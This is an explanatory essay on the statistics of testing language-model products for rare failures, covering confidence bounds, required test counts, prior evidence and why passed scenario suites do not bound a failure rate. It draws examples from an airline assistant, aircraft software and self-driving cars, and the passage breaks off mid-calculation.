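# Testing language-model systems for rare failures, and why passed scenarios give no confidence bound

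## Failure probability and confidence bounds for a language-model system

A large language model is a program that computes how a text might continue. Companies build chat assistants, search tools and coding agents around such models. Before release, they usually test these products on hand-picked situations, such as a list of awkward customer questions with notes on what an acceptable answer would be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts a typical evaluation set at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed models at billions of queries a day. A failure can therefore be too rare to show up in testing and still happen daily after release. Testers must define what counts as a failure, and which uses to include, before they can work out statistically how far a clean test result limits the rate of such failures.

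An airline's customer-service assistant fails if it ever promises a refund outside the airline's policy. A similar failure led to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. A customer whose grandmother had died used the chatbot on Air Canada's website and read that they could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy page ruled out applications after travel. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it used, so the case illustrates the failure but may not have involved a language model.

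### From input to output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens according to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Given a text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of three tokens. After "The dog chased", the scores 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car" become probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. It repeats this until it draws a special end marker or the output reaches a length limit.

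Many systems have a setting called the temperature, which divides the scores before they are converted to probabilities. At temperature 0.5, the toy scores give "cat" a probability of about 0.86 and "car" about 0.02. At temperature 2, "cat" falls to 0.50 and "car" rises to 0.19. So a low temperature makes an unlikely continuation rarer but leaves it possible. Removing it requires a cut-off, such as top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable tokens, or greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable one. Under greedy decoding, the same input should always produce the same output, though in practice it sometimes does not.

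The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, point out that this procedure imposes no hard logical constraint, so a model can write that 2 × 2 = 5, though the probability may be very low. Similarly, the airline's instruction never to promise refunds outside policy is more text for the model to condition on, so it makes bad replies less likely but not impossible.

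In a product, the input is everything the model responds to in one use. It includes the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt, and earlier messages in the conversation. Search software may also fetch documents, such as the refund policy, and paste them in. If the model can use tools, it outputs a structured request, say for the customer's booking record. As Barolo describes, the surrounding application then carries out the request and appends the result to the text, and the model continues from there. An input that is a single text can also be called a prompt. Two customers who type the same question but have different bookings on file present two different inputs.

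For the airline, one reply counts as one use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) instead counts a whole billing-dispute conversation as one use. The choice of unit changes the failure probability. If 1 in 10,000 replies goes wrong and each conversation has ten replies, up to 1 in 1,000 conversations contains a failure.

### The failure rate

A judge, which software engineers call an oracle, labels each output as a failure or not. The judge may be a person, a program or another model. B(x, o) is 1 if the judge labels output o, produced for input x, as a failure, and 0 otherwise. The airline's judge needs to see x as well as o, because whether a refund is outside policy depends on the customer's booking. It also needs a rule for ambiguous sentences like "I'm sure we can sort something out for you." Real judges make mistakes, and Zhao distinguishes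 the actual failure from the judgement about it. The definitions below assume that the judge makes no mistakes.

Now fix one input x and let the model answer it again and again. The per-prompt failure probability is the share of failures in the long run:

p(x) = Pr[B(x, O) = 1], where O is one sampled output for x.

It equals the summed probability of every output that the judge would label a failure. Jones and colleagues call it the elicitation probability.

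Some inputs occur far more often than others. The deployment distribution D gives the probability D(x) with which each input x occurs in real use. Software engineers know it as the operational profile, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, carry the idea over to language models. The failure rate θ is the average of p(x) over this distribution:

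θ = Σ D(x) p(x), summed over all inputs x.

Zhao gives the corresponding sum for conventional software, where a fixed program either fails on an input or does not, so p(x) is always 0 or 1. For a model that samples its outputs, p(x) can also be any value in between.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of the airline's replies concern flight times and baggage, where the assistant never promises a refund. Another 9.9% answer ordinary refund questions, with p(x) = 1/10,000. The remaining 0.1% answer bereaved customers who ask for money back after travelling, with p(x) = 1/50. Then θ is 0.099 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.02, or about 3 in 100,000, and about two thirds of it comes from the replies to bereaved customers. If the same assistant served an airline where bereavement requests made up 1% of replies, with fewer flight-time questions to compensate, θ would rise to about 21 in 100,000. Because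 θ can change this much without any change to the software, a failure rate is incomplete unless the distribution of requests is also given.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues define reliability as the probability of completing the next n tasks without a failure. If the tasks are independent draws from D, this probability is (1 − θ)ⁿ. For the first airline, 1,000 replies have a 97% chance of containing no bad promise, while a million replies will contain about thirty.

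### Four ways to state a test result

Suppose testers draw 1,000 inputs at random from D, collect one reply to each, and find four bad promises. They can make several different statements based on a test like this, and people often confuse them.

A pass on one run means the judge found a single reply acceptable. The after-travel bereavement request has a failure probability of p(x) = 1/50, so it passes 98 times in 100 on average, and one pass does little to distinguish it from a harmless input.

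The observed failure fraction is 4 in 1,000, or 0.4%, and it describes only those thousand replies. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues say most benchmark scores have the same limit, because they summarise results on a fixed dataset without modelling how the data arose, and so give no basis for predicting results on future inputs.

An error bar treats the thousand replies as a sample and the 0.4% as an estimate of θ. The usual standard error is √(f(1 − f)/n), where f is the observed fraction of failures and n is the number of tests. Here it is 0.2 percentage points, so a bar extending 1.96 standard errors on either side runs from 0.01% to 0.79%. This method assumes that f follows a bell curve around θ. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, a paper on self-driving cars, that this approximation breaks down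 when failures are very rare. If the test finds no failures, f and the standard error are both 0, so the bar has no width and wrongly implies that the assistant never fails.

To find an upper confidence bound, the testers work out how high θ could be before their result became implausible. If θ were 0.91%, four or fewer failures in 1,000 tests would occur only 5% of the time, and they would occur even less often if θ were higher. The 95% upper bound is therefore 0.91%, more than twice the observed fraction of 0.4%. With no failures, the same procedure still gives a bound above zero, whose size depends on the number of tests.

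A release decision can depend on whether it uses the estimated failure rate or the upper confidence bound. In a hypothetical example of Zhao's, a billing assistant may go live only if the 95% upper bound on serious failures is below 2.5% of conversations. The tests give an estimate of 1.8% and an upper bound of 2.9%. Because the bound is above 2.5%, the evidence does not support releasing the assistant. The true rate may still be below 2.5%, but there is too little data to rule out a higher one.

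The "95%" describes the procedure. If many teams each drew their own 1,000 inputs from D and computed a bound in the same way, in the long run at most 5% of them would get a bound below the true θ. For any one team, θ is a fixed number that is either below 0.91% or not, so the result does not mean that θ has a 95% probability of being below 0.91%. A probability statement about θ requires the Bayesian approach, which starts with a prior, a statement of how plausible each value of θ was before the tests, and updates it on the results. With a prior that treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, four failures in 1,000 happen to give almost the same figure, but a different prior would change it.

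Another mistake, perhaps a more common one, is to assume the confidence level accounts for everything that could be wrong with the test. The 5% accounts only for the chance of an unlucky sample. As Zhao observes, more observations do not by themselves correct an unrepresentative distribution, a biased judge or a false assumption of independence.

### Scenarios and the long tail

The thousand inputs above are a random sample from D, but most test suites are not. The literature on self-driving cars calls a developing situation on the road a scenario, and distinguishes levels of detail, from a plain-language description to a concrete scenario in which every parameter has a value. The same distinction applies to the airline. "A bereaved customer asks for a refund after travelling" is a plain-language scenario that covers a very large number of inputs. A concrete scenario specifies the exact messages,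 the booking record and the policy text, so it is a single input.

Scenario-based testing uses situations that people or a search program have chosen or constructed. It is attractive because it saves effort. Zhao and colleagues describe the aim for cars as producing challenging situations on purpose, in simulation or on a proving ground, instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. Testers at the airline would see an after-travel bereavement request about once in a thousand randomly drawn replies, but they can write fifty such requests as scenarios in an afternoon.

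Testers cannot easily write down the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together account for a noticeable share of use or of failures. If 5,000 kinds of unusual request each made up 1 in 100,000 replies, together they would make up 5% of the airline's traffic. A suite that included 200 of these kinds would cover 0.2% of traffic and leave the other 4.8% untested. If the assistant made a bad promise in one of every fifty replies to the untested kinds, they alone would contribute nearly 1 in 1,000 to θ.

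### The argument against passed scenarios

The case against drawing confidence from a set of passed scenarios rests on four premises.

1. A bound on the rate of a rare failure requires very many tests.
2. Chosen scenarios are not a random sample of use.
3. No set of tests can cover the inputs that a language-model system accepts.
4. One run does not settle a scenario, because the next run on the same input may come out differently.

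Software-testing research already describes parts of this problem. *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* (2025) describes the input space of LLM applications as open and semantically unbounded, and *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2025) notes that repeated queries can return inconsistent outputs.

In its strongest form, the argument is meant to show that testing cannot give statistical confidence about rare failures in a language-model system, because no number of passed tests gives a useful upper confidence bound on the failure probability θ. The premises might support only the weaker conclusion that scenario tests find faults but do not measure how often those faults cause failures in use.

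Software engineering has long distinguished debug testing from acceptance testing. In Zhao's account, engineers use debug testing to find failures and remove their causes, and they favour hard or suspicious cases. In acceptance testing, they treat the system as if it were already in use and judge whether the evidence supports a stated claim about the remaining risk. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Zhao illustrates this with E. N. Adams's study of large IBM software products, in which many of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

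If only the weaker conclusion holds, testers can still obtain a bound if they can draw enough inputs at random from D or from another distribution they specify. A bound from another distribution would hold for that distribution, and extending it to D would require a further argument.

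## How many tests a bound on a rare failure requires

The most direct way to bound θ is to draw inputs at random from the deployment distribution D, run the system once on each, and count the failures. This is direct sampling. Like n independent uses, n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. If no test fails, the 95% upper confidence bound is the θ at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

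(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − θ). The numerator is −2.996, and for small θ the denominator is almost exactly −θ, so

n ≈ 3/θ.

If a system passes all n tests, the 95% confidence upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. At 99% confidence the bound is about 4.6/n, which is how Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, calculates that claiming a failure rate of one in a million requires 4.61 million passed tests.

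| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed at 95% | Clean tests needed at 99% | Failures at that rate with 10 million uses a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 100,000 a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 10,000 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 1,000 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 100 a day |
| 1 in 1 million | 3.0 million | 4.6 million | 10 a day |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million | 1 a day |
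| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 461 million | 1 every 10 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3.0 billion | 4.6 billion | 1 every 100 days |

Suppose an assistant with 10 million uses a day passes 3,000 tests drawn from D. The upper bound on its failure rate is then 0.1%, or 10,000 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but an assistant that fails several thousand times a day could also pass all 3,000 tests. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million tests without a failure, equal to three days of the assistant's traffic. In general, ruling out a failure rate of one in N uses takes about 3N tests without a failure.

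### When some tests fail

The general rule carries the names of the statisticians C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson. If k of n tests fail, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the θ at which k or fewer failures would occur 5% of the time:

Σ C(n, i) θⁱ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. With k = 0 only the term (1 − θ)ⁿ remains. The bound of 0.91% for four bad promises in 1,000 replies comes from the same equation. For rare failures the solution is close to a fixed number divided by n. That number is 3.00 for no failures, 4.74 for one, 6.30 for two, 9.15 for four and 16.96 for ten. A bound of 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 4,740 tests if one of them fails.

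A plan that tolerates no failures needs the fewest tests, but it often rejects systems that meet the target. If the target is 1 in 1,000 and a system's true rate is 1 in 2,000, it has only a 22% chance of passing 2,995 tests without a failure. Even a system with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 is rejected about a quarter of the time. Testers who expect an occasional failure do better to choose a larger n and allow for some, but they have to decide this beforehand. Suppose they plan 3,000 tests, see one failure, and run 1,740 more to reach the number required when one failure is allowed. A system whose true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 now has two chances to pass, and it passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

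The usual error bar, which has no width when no test fails, does much worse. If θ = 1/1,000 and n = 1,000, there is a 37% chance that no test fails, and the bar then misses θ. It contains θ in nearly all other cases, so a bar labelled 95% contains the true rate about 63% of the time.

*Position* (2025), a paper on error bars in language-model evaluation, shows this breakdown in small-sample simulations. All the methods it compares approach their stated coverage when the number of questions is large, but only Bayesian and Wilson intervals do so when it is small. A Wilson interval contains every θ for which the observed fraction lies within the chosen number of standard errors, with the standard error computed from θ instead of from the observed fraction. It therefore keeps some width after a clean run. For 1,000 clean tests, its one-sided 95% bound is 0.27%, against 0.30% from Clopper–Pearson.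 The Wilson bound is slightly too optimistic, since a system with θ = 0.28% passes all 1,000 tests 6% of the time, more than the 5% that a 95% bound allows. Clopper–Pearson never exceeds its stated error rate, which is a reason to prefer it for release decisions.

*Position* advises against using the normal approximation with fewer than a few hundred datapoints. That threshold is too low for rare failures, as the example with 1,000 tests shows, because the approximation's accuracy depends on the number of failures. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars, Kalra and Paddock used the approximation only where they expected more than 30 failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, that would require more than 30,000 tests.

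### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this arithmetic in the early 1990s with aircraft computers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that requirements for a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour had prompted their work on the subject. Aircraft fly so many hours that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

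*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) calculates how long it would take to test a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure during a ten-hour mission. If the probability of failure per input is constant, the mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running a single copy would wait 1,141,550 years on average to see one failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would wait 114 years. One observed failure would also be far too little for a good estimate.

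Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement can still require impractically long testing. Butler and Finelli applied this approach to published data. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. A flight-control system that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, the program would reach that level after 23 repairs, but finding the twenty-third bug alone would take some 340,000 years of testing. The frequent bugs turn up early, so each later one takes longer to find, and fixing it reduces the failure probability by less.

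Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. They asked what an observer should expect after a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, if the observer started with no view about its failure rate. With their way of representing ignorance, the probability that it survives a further time t is

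t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t = t₀, this probability is one half. A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds of another thousand, and demonstrating a median time to failure of 10⁹ hours requires 10⁹ hours of operation without failure. If we count uses instead of hours, the assistant with 3,000 clean tests has even odds of failing within its next 3,000 uses. A service with 10 million uses a day reaches that number in 26 seconds.

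Both papers show that testing cannot establish such high reliability, even if the software achieves it. Littlewood and Strigini therefore suggested designing the surrounding system so that the software does not need to be so reliable. British nuclear guidelines, for instance, forbade safety analysts from assuming a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, and relied on separate safety mechanisms for any further reduction in risk. Testing can establish a rate of 10⁻⁴ with about 30,000 failure-free demands.

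Butler and Finelli's paper also describes an exception that matters for language models. Their totals are so large because a flight computer processes inputs continuously and, in their main example, testing runs no faster than flight. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, meeting the same requirement takes about 1.3 years of testing, or 16 days if it receives one input a month. They thought such systems were too unusual to help with flight control. But an airline's refund assistant answers separate requests, and its owner can run many copies at once, so generating three million test replies is a large but feasible computing job.

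Labelling the replies may be harder than generating them. Ashmore describes an automated set-up that ran 320 tests of a control algorithm per second on each processor core. The algorithm alone could run about a million times a second, and checking the results accounted for most of the slowdown. If a person needs one minute to judge a reply, three million replies take 50,000 hours. An automatic judge would be faster, but its own mistakes would then become the problem.

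### 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving fleet does no worse, its operator needs

n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 2.996/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

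That distance is only enough to show that the death rate is below a benchmark. Estimating the rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, or (1.96/0.2)², which would take 8.8 billion miles if the cars are as dangerous as human drivers. More common harms require much less driving. Reported injuries occurred at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, and ruling out that rate takes under 4 million miles without an injury. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not drive enough test miles before release to establish safety in terms of deaths.

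By June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in several American cities. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is about 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 at the human rate. The reported reduction is 95% for crashes that cause a serious injury or death.

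The mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's figure, but that figure assumes no deaths. *Data*, a news report on Waymo's record in Phoenix, mentions a death in September 2025 that appears in federal crash records. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and was hit by another vehicle. If that were the only death in the 271.3 million miles, the 95% upper bound would be about 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles, which is above the 2013 human average. The comparison is rough because Waymo's figures cover city streets and the human average covers all roads. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to judge deaths separately.

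An outside analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covered about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and excluded incidents that people would not normally report to the police. It also found fewer injury crashes, 81% fewer per mile than for human drivers, and 68% fewer crashes overall. Results varied widely by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

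A fleet in service covers distances that no developer could practically drive before release. Those miles also come from actual use, at least for the streets and weather in which the cars operate, so nobody needs to argue that a test track resembles the road. But the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates, and the company must justify the release on other grounds. Waymo bases each release on a separate safety case and later uses the crash record to check that process.

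The operator of a language-model service could do something similar with a gradual release. Sending 1% of 10 million daily uses to a new version gives 100,000 uses a day and 3 million in a month. If the judge labels all 3 million and finds no failure, the bound on that version's failure rate is 1 in a million for the users and requests in the sample. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, about ten failures would occur on the first day, and the operator could withdraw the version.

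This works only if someone notices the failures. The Insurance Institute considers the current reporting system inadequate for monitoring a much larger driverless fleet, partly because companies must report their crashes but not their miles. The operator of a chat service, by contrast, knows exactly how many replies it has sent, but a customer who receives a false refund promise may not find out that it is false for weeks, if ever.

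### Independence, updates and labels

All these counts assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model of what happens otherwise. Let λ be the probability that a test fails given that the test before it failed. With independent tests λ equals θ. If λ is larger, failures come in runs, and the probability that n tests all pass is

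(1 − θ)(1 − (1 − λ)θ/(1 − θ))ⁿ⁻¹.

When θ is small and λ is not too close to 1, this probability is almost the same as that of passing (1 − λ)n independent tests, so (1 − λ)n is the effective sample size. With λ = 0.5, 3,000 passed tests count as 1,500 independent ones, and the bound doubles to 0.2%. With λ = 0.9, they count as 300, and the bound is 1%. With λ = 1, every test repeats the result of the first, so they count as one.

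Testers of a language model can partly control whether their tests are independent. If the assistant keeps no memory between conversations and the testers draw each input separately from D, the tests are independent, even when the failures all come from one kind of request. Tests become dependent when testers save effort, for example by judging ten replies from each of 300 conversations, or by rewording each of 300 questions ten times. For the conversations, a simple and safe choice is to count each one as a single test. If none of the 300 contains a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of all conversations do. If all conversations have ten replies, the same bound holds for the failure rate per reply.

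The count also applies only while the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it may be. Only another long run without failure would show that the repair did no harm. For the airline's assistant, a new model, a rewritten system prompt or a different way of fetching the refund policy could change p(x) on many inputs at once, so strictly speaking the count must restart after each change.

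Pooling the tests of several versions does not give a tighter bound on the newest version's failure rate. Suppose an old version passed 2.9 million tests and its replacement has passed 100,000. Together, these tests bound the average failure rate of the two versions, weighted by number of tests, at 1 in a million. The new version has one thirtieth of the weight in that average, so its own rate could be as high as 30 in a million, the same bound that its 100,000 tests give alone. Waymo's figures also pool software releases, so they describe the service over several years and are weaker evidence about the software now in the cars. Zhao and colleagues list software updates and changing environments among the reasons why a self-driving car's failure probability may not be constant, though they still regard a constant probability as a useful approximation.

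Wrong labels also loosen the bound. If the judge misses half of all failures, 3,000 passes give an upper bound of 0.1% on the rate of failures it would catch and 0.2% on the rate of all failures.

### Starting from prior evidence

Testers may need fewer tests than these large numbers suggest, because they usually know something about the system already. They may know how earlier versions performed, or have analysed parts of the system separately. A Bayesian calculation can include this knowledge, but it normally requires a full prior, which few people can defend in detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, as Salako and Zhao describe it, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then finds the lowest confidence given by any prior consistent with those beliefs.

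Suppose the airline wants 95% confidence that θ is at most 1 in 1,000. From past experience, its testers are 90% sure that θ is at most 1 in 10,000, but they don't specify how the probability is distributed on either side of that figure.

The least favourable prior is easy to find. The 90% should sit where a clean run supports it least, which is at exactly 1 in 10,000, the highest value allowed. The remaining 10% should sit where it does the most damage, just above the target of 1 in 1,000. There it counts against the claim, while still making a clean run as likely as any value above the target can. Each part is then multiplied by the probability that it gives to n clean tests, and the confidence that θ meets the target is

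0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ).

With n = 830, the first term is 0.828 and the second is 0.0436, so the confidence is 0.828/0.872, or 95%. The prior evidence reduces the number of tests required from 2,995 to 830.

The saving depends heavily on the 90%:

| Prior confidence that θ is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence that θ is at most 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
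| 10% | 5,710 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

Someone who starts at 50% confidence needs more tests than the ordinary bound requires. After the same 830 clean tests, their confidence is only 68%. The result also depends on which failure rate the prior confidence refers to. If the testers are 90% sure that θ is below 1 in 2,000, they need 1,494 tests. If they are 90% sure only that θ meets the target of 1 in 1,000, the least favourable prior puts its probability just below and just above that target. Clean tests then cannot distinguish these cases, and confidence stays at 90% however many tests the system passes. Zhao and colleagues warn more generally that Bayesian results are sensitive to prior knowledge and to how the assessor expresses it mathematically.

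Unlike a confidence bound, this 95% also depends on what the testers believed before testing. A system with a true failure rate just above 1 in 1,000 would pass all 830 tests 44% of the time. The calculation discounts that possibility because the testers thought such a system unlikely. If they were wrong, the procedure doesn't limit the error to 5%.

A prior can't replace most of the testing either. To need only 30 clean tests instead of 2,995, the testers would have to be 94.9% sure beforehand that θ was at most 1 in 10,000, and the tests would add almost nothing to their confidence. Littlewood and Strigini found the same for a more extreme requirement, where an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must more or less believe in that median before testing.

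Doubt about independence can limit how confident testers become. In the airline example, suppose the testers take one of the ten percentage points they assigned to unfavourable possibilities and give it to the possibility that θ is just above the target and every test repeats the result of the first. If that were true, a run of any length would almost certainly be clean. The testers' confidence then never rises above about 98.1%, and it begins to fall after about 4,500 tests. This is a simplified version of the case that worries Salako and Zhao, in which software is very likely to pass a long test despite an unacceptable failure rate.

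Much therefore depends on whether the testers can justify their 90%. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a development process that has succeeded n times out of n. If the observer had no earlier view of the process and each new product has the same chance of success, the expected probability that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes give 90%. The airline would need eight earlier versions with failure rates of at most 1 in 10,000. Showing this at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 failure-free uses per version, or 240,000 for all eight. A service with 10 million uses a day produces 30,000 replies in under five minutes, so past operation could supply enough data if someone labelled the replies. It is harder to show that the ninth version resembles the other eight closely enough. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between software products,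 and a new underlying model may have little in common with the old one even if they share a name.

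## Why a set of passed scenarios does not give a failure rate

The 3/n bound holds only for random draws from the deployment distribution D, and most test suites consist of chosen scenarios. Developers can use such a suite to improve a system a great deal, but the suite's pass rate has no fixed relation to the failure rate θ.

### Finding faults and measuring reliability

In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) compare debug testing, which probes suspicious cases, with operational testing, their name for acceptance testing, which imitates real use. Operational testing also finds faults, and it tends to find the important ones first, because random inputs that imitate real use often trigger the faults that customers trigger often.

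A method that finds more faults can leave a program less reliable than one that finds fewer, if the faults it misses cause failures more often. Zhao and colleagues report that over 60% of the faults in Adams's study of IBM software were "5,000-year bugs", which a typical user would encounter about once in 5,000 years. Suppose a typical user of a chat service makes ten requests a day. A 5,000-year bug then affects about one request in 18 million, so it causes a failure about every two days in a service that handles 10 million requests a day. In the same service, a fault that each user encounters once in five years causes about 550 failures a day.

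The word "fault" is hard to define. Frankl and colleagues point out that programmers usually identify a fault by what they changed to remove it, and that another team might have changed something else. Their model therefore uses failure regions, which are sets of inputs on which the program fails. It assumes that each fix removes a region and creates no new failures. That assumption is much riskier for a language model. If the airline's testers see a false bereavement promise, they may add a sentence to the system prompt. The sentence could stop the promise for the wording they tested but not for others, and could change the replies to unrelated questions.

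### What full coverage leaves open

Developers of self-driving cars cannot test every combination of speeds, positions and weather, so they need a rule for when to stop. A common choice is a coverage criterion, which divides the possible situations into classes and requires testing every class. Zhao and colleagues object that the division is partly arbitrary, because someone has to decide how to cut continuous quantities into ranges. The airline could define a long conversation as one with more than five messages or more than ten, and it would reach 100% coverage with different tests in each case.

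The risk that remains after full coverage is also unknown. Let wᵢ be the share of real uses that fall in class i, and θᵢ the share of those uses that fail. Then

θ = Σ θᵢwᵢ, summed over all classes.

Full coverage means that every class has had at least one test. It fixes neither the weights nor the failure rates within the classes.

Suppose testers know that one class fails 1% of the time and that the others never fail. If that class makes up 1 in 100,000 uses, θ is 1 in 10 million. If it makes up half of all uses, θ is 1 in 200. The same test results are therefore compatible with failure rates that differ by a factor of 50,000. Product specifications rarely include how often each class occurs. For cars, the specification includes an operational design domain, the set of conditions for which engineers designed the driving system. Zhao and colleagues describe it as an operational profile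 without an explicit distribution. A list of the topics that an assistant should handle also leaves out how often each topic comes up.

Estimating a within-class rate θᵢ directly is a separate problem, because it requires random draws from the real uses in class i. Zhao and colleagues note that testers normally generate scenarios within a class from a different distribution that they think is more efficient, for example with an optimisation algorithm. Testers can reweight the results if they know the probability with which they picked each scenario and how it compares with real use, but they usually can't do this with handwritten scenarios.

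Suppose 2% of the airline's bereaved customers flew with a partner airline, and the assistant makes a false promise to every one of them. Then θᵢ is at least 2%. If the testers write fifty bereavement requests, all about the airline's own flights, all fifty may pass, and five thousand more like them would not reveal the false promises.

### A rare fault and a common one

In partition testing, testers divide a program's inputs into classes and test within each. Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, tried to explain why earlier studies had found almost no advantage over random sampling, even though random sampling ignores everything the testers know about the program. In one of those studies, by Duran and Ntafos, 32 random tests were as effective on average as one test in each of 25 classes.

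A simple case shows why partition testing has only a small advantage over random testing. Suppose K classes are equally common in use, each gets one test, and all the failures are in a single class where every input fails. Partition testing is then certain to find a failure. K random tests all miss that class with probability (1 − 1/K)ᴷ, which is about 37% when K is large, so they find a failure about 63% of the time. With equally common classes and one test each, this is the largest relative advantage partition testing can have.

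Hamlet and Taylor then simulated many variations. Partition testing gained its advantage from putting extra tests where failures were likely, and it could do worse than random testing if the failures were elsewhere. It mattered little whether the inputs within each class behaved alike, although Hamlet and Taylor had expected partition testing to do best when they did, since one test could then stand for the rest.

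The effect is large when some classes are more common than others. Suppose testers can run 10,000 tests across 100 classes, and only one class contains a fault. They can run 100 scenarios in each class or draw all 10,000 inputs from D. To favor the scenarios, assume that they are drawn at random from the real uses in their class and that a single failure leads to a complete fix.

| | Fault in a rare class | Fault in a common class |
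|---|---|---|
| Share of uses in the faulty class | 0.001% | 50% |
| Share of that class that fails | 1% | 0.01% |
| Failure rate θ | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| Chance that scenario tests find the fault | 63% | 1% |
| Chance that random tests find the fault | 0.1% | 39% |
| Failures a day before testing, with 10 million uses | 1 | 500 |
| Average failures a day after scenario tests | 0.37 | 495 |
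| Average failures a day after random tests | 1.0 | 303 |

If each test has probability p of exposing a fault, then n independent tests expose it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For the rare class, each scenario has a 1 in 100 chance of exposing the fault, so 100 scenarios find it 63% of the time. Each random draw has a 1 in 10 million chance, so 10,000 draws find it 0.1% of the time. For the common class, the chances are 1 in 10,000 per scenario and 1 in 20,000 per draw, so 100 scenarios find the fault 1% of the time and 10,000 draws find it 39% of the time.

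Scenario tests are far better at finding the rare fault, but fixing it gains little. Although they have only a 1% chance of finding the common fault, testing for it prevents about five failures a day on average, compared with 0.63 for the rare fault. If the common fault exists, the scenario suite still passes without a failure 99% of the time, while the assistant fails 500 times a day.

Zhao and colleagues use a model from Frankl and colleagues to work out when each method is better. If tests are split equally over n classes, a class that makes up less than 1/n of use (here, 1%) gets more tests from the scenario suite than from random sampling. If a fault is spread evenly over all the classes, how the tests are divided makes no difference, and scenario tests are better only if the testers' inputs trigger the fault more often than real uses do.

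### Combining the classes into one bound

Testers might still hope to get a bound on θ by bounding each class and adding up the results. Suppose all 10,000 scenarios pass, 100 in each class. If the 100 class bounds are all to be correct together with 95% confidence, each can have only about a 0.05% chance of being wrong. The bound for one class is then the U that solves

(1 − U)¹⁰⁰ = 0.0005,

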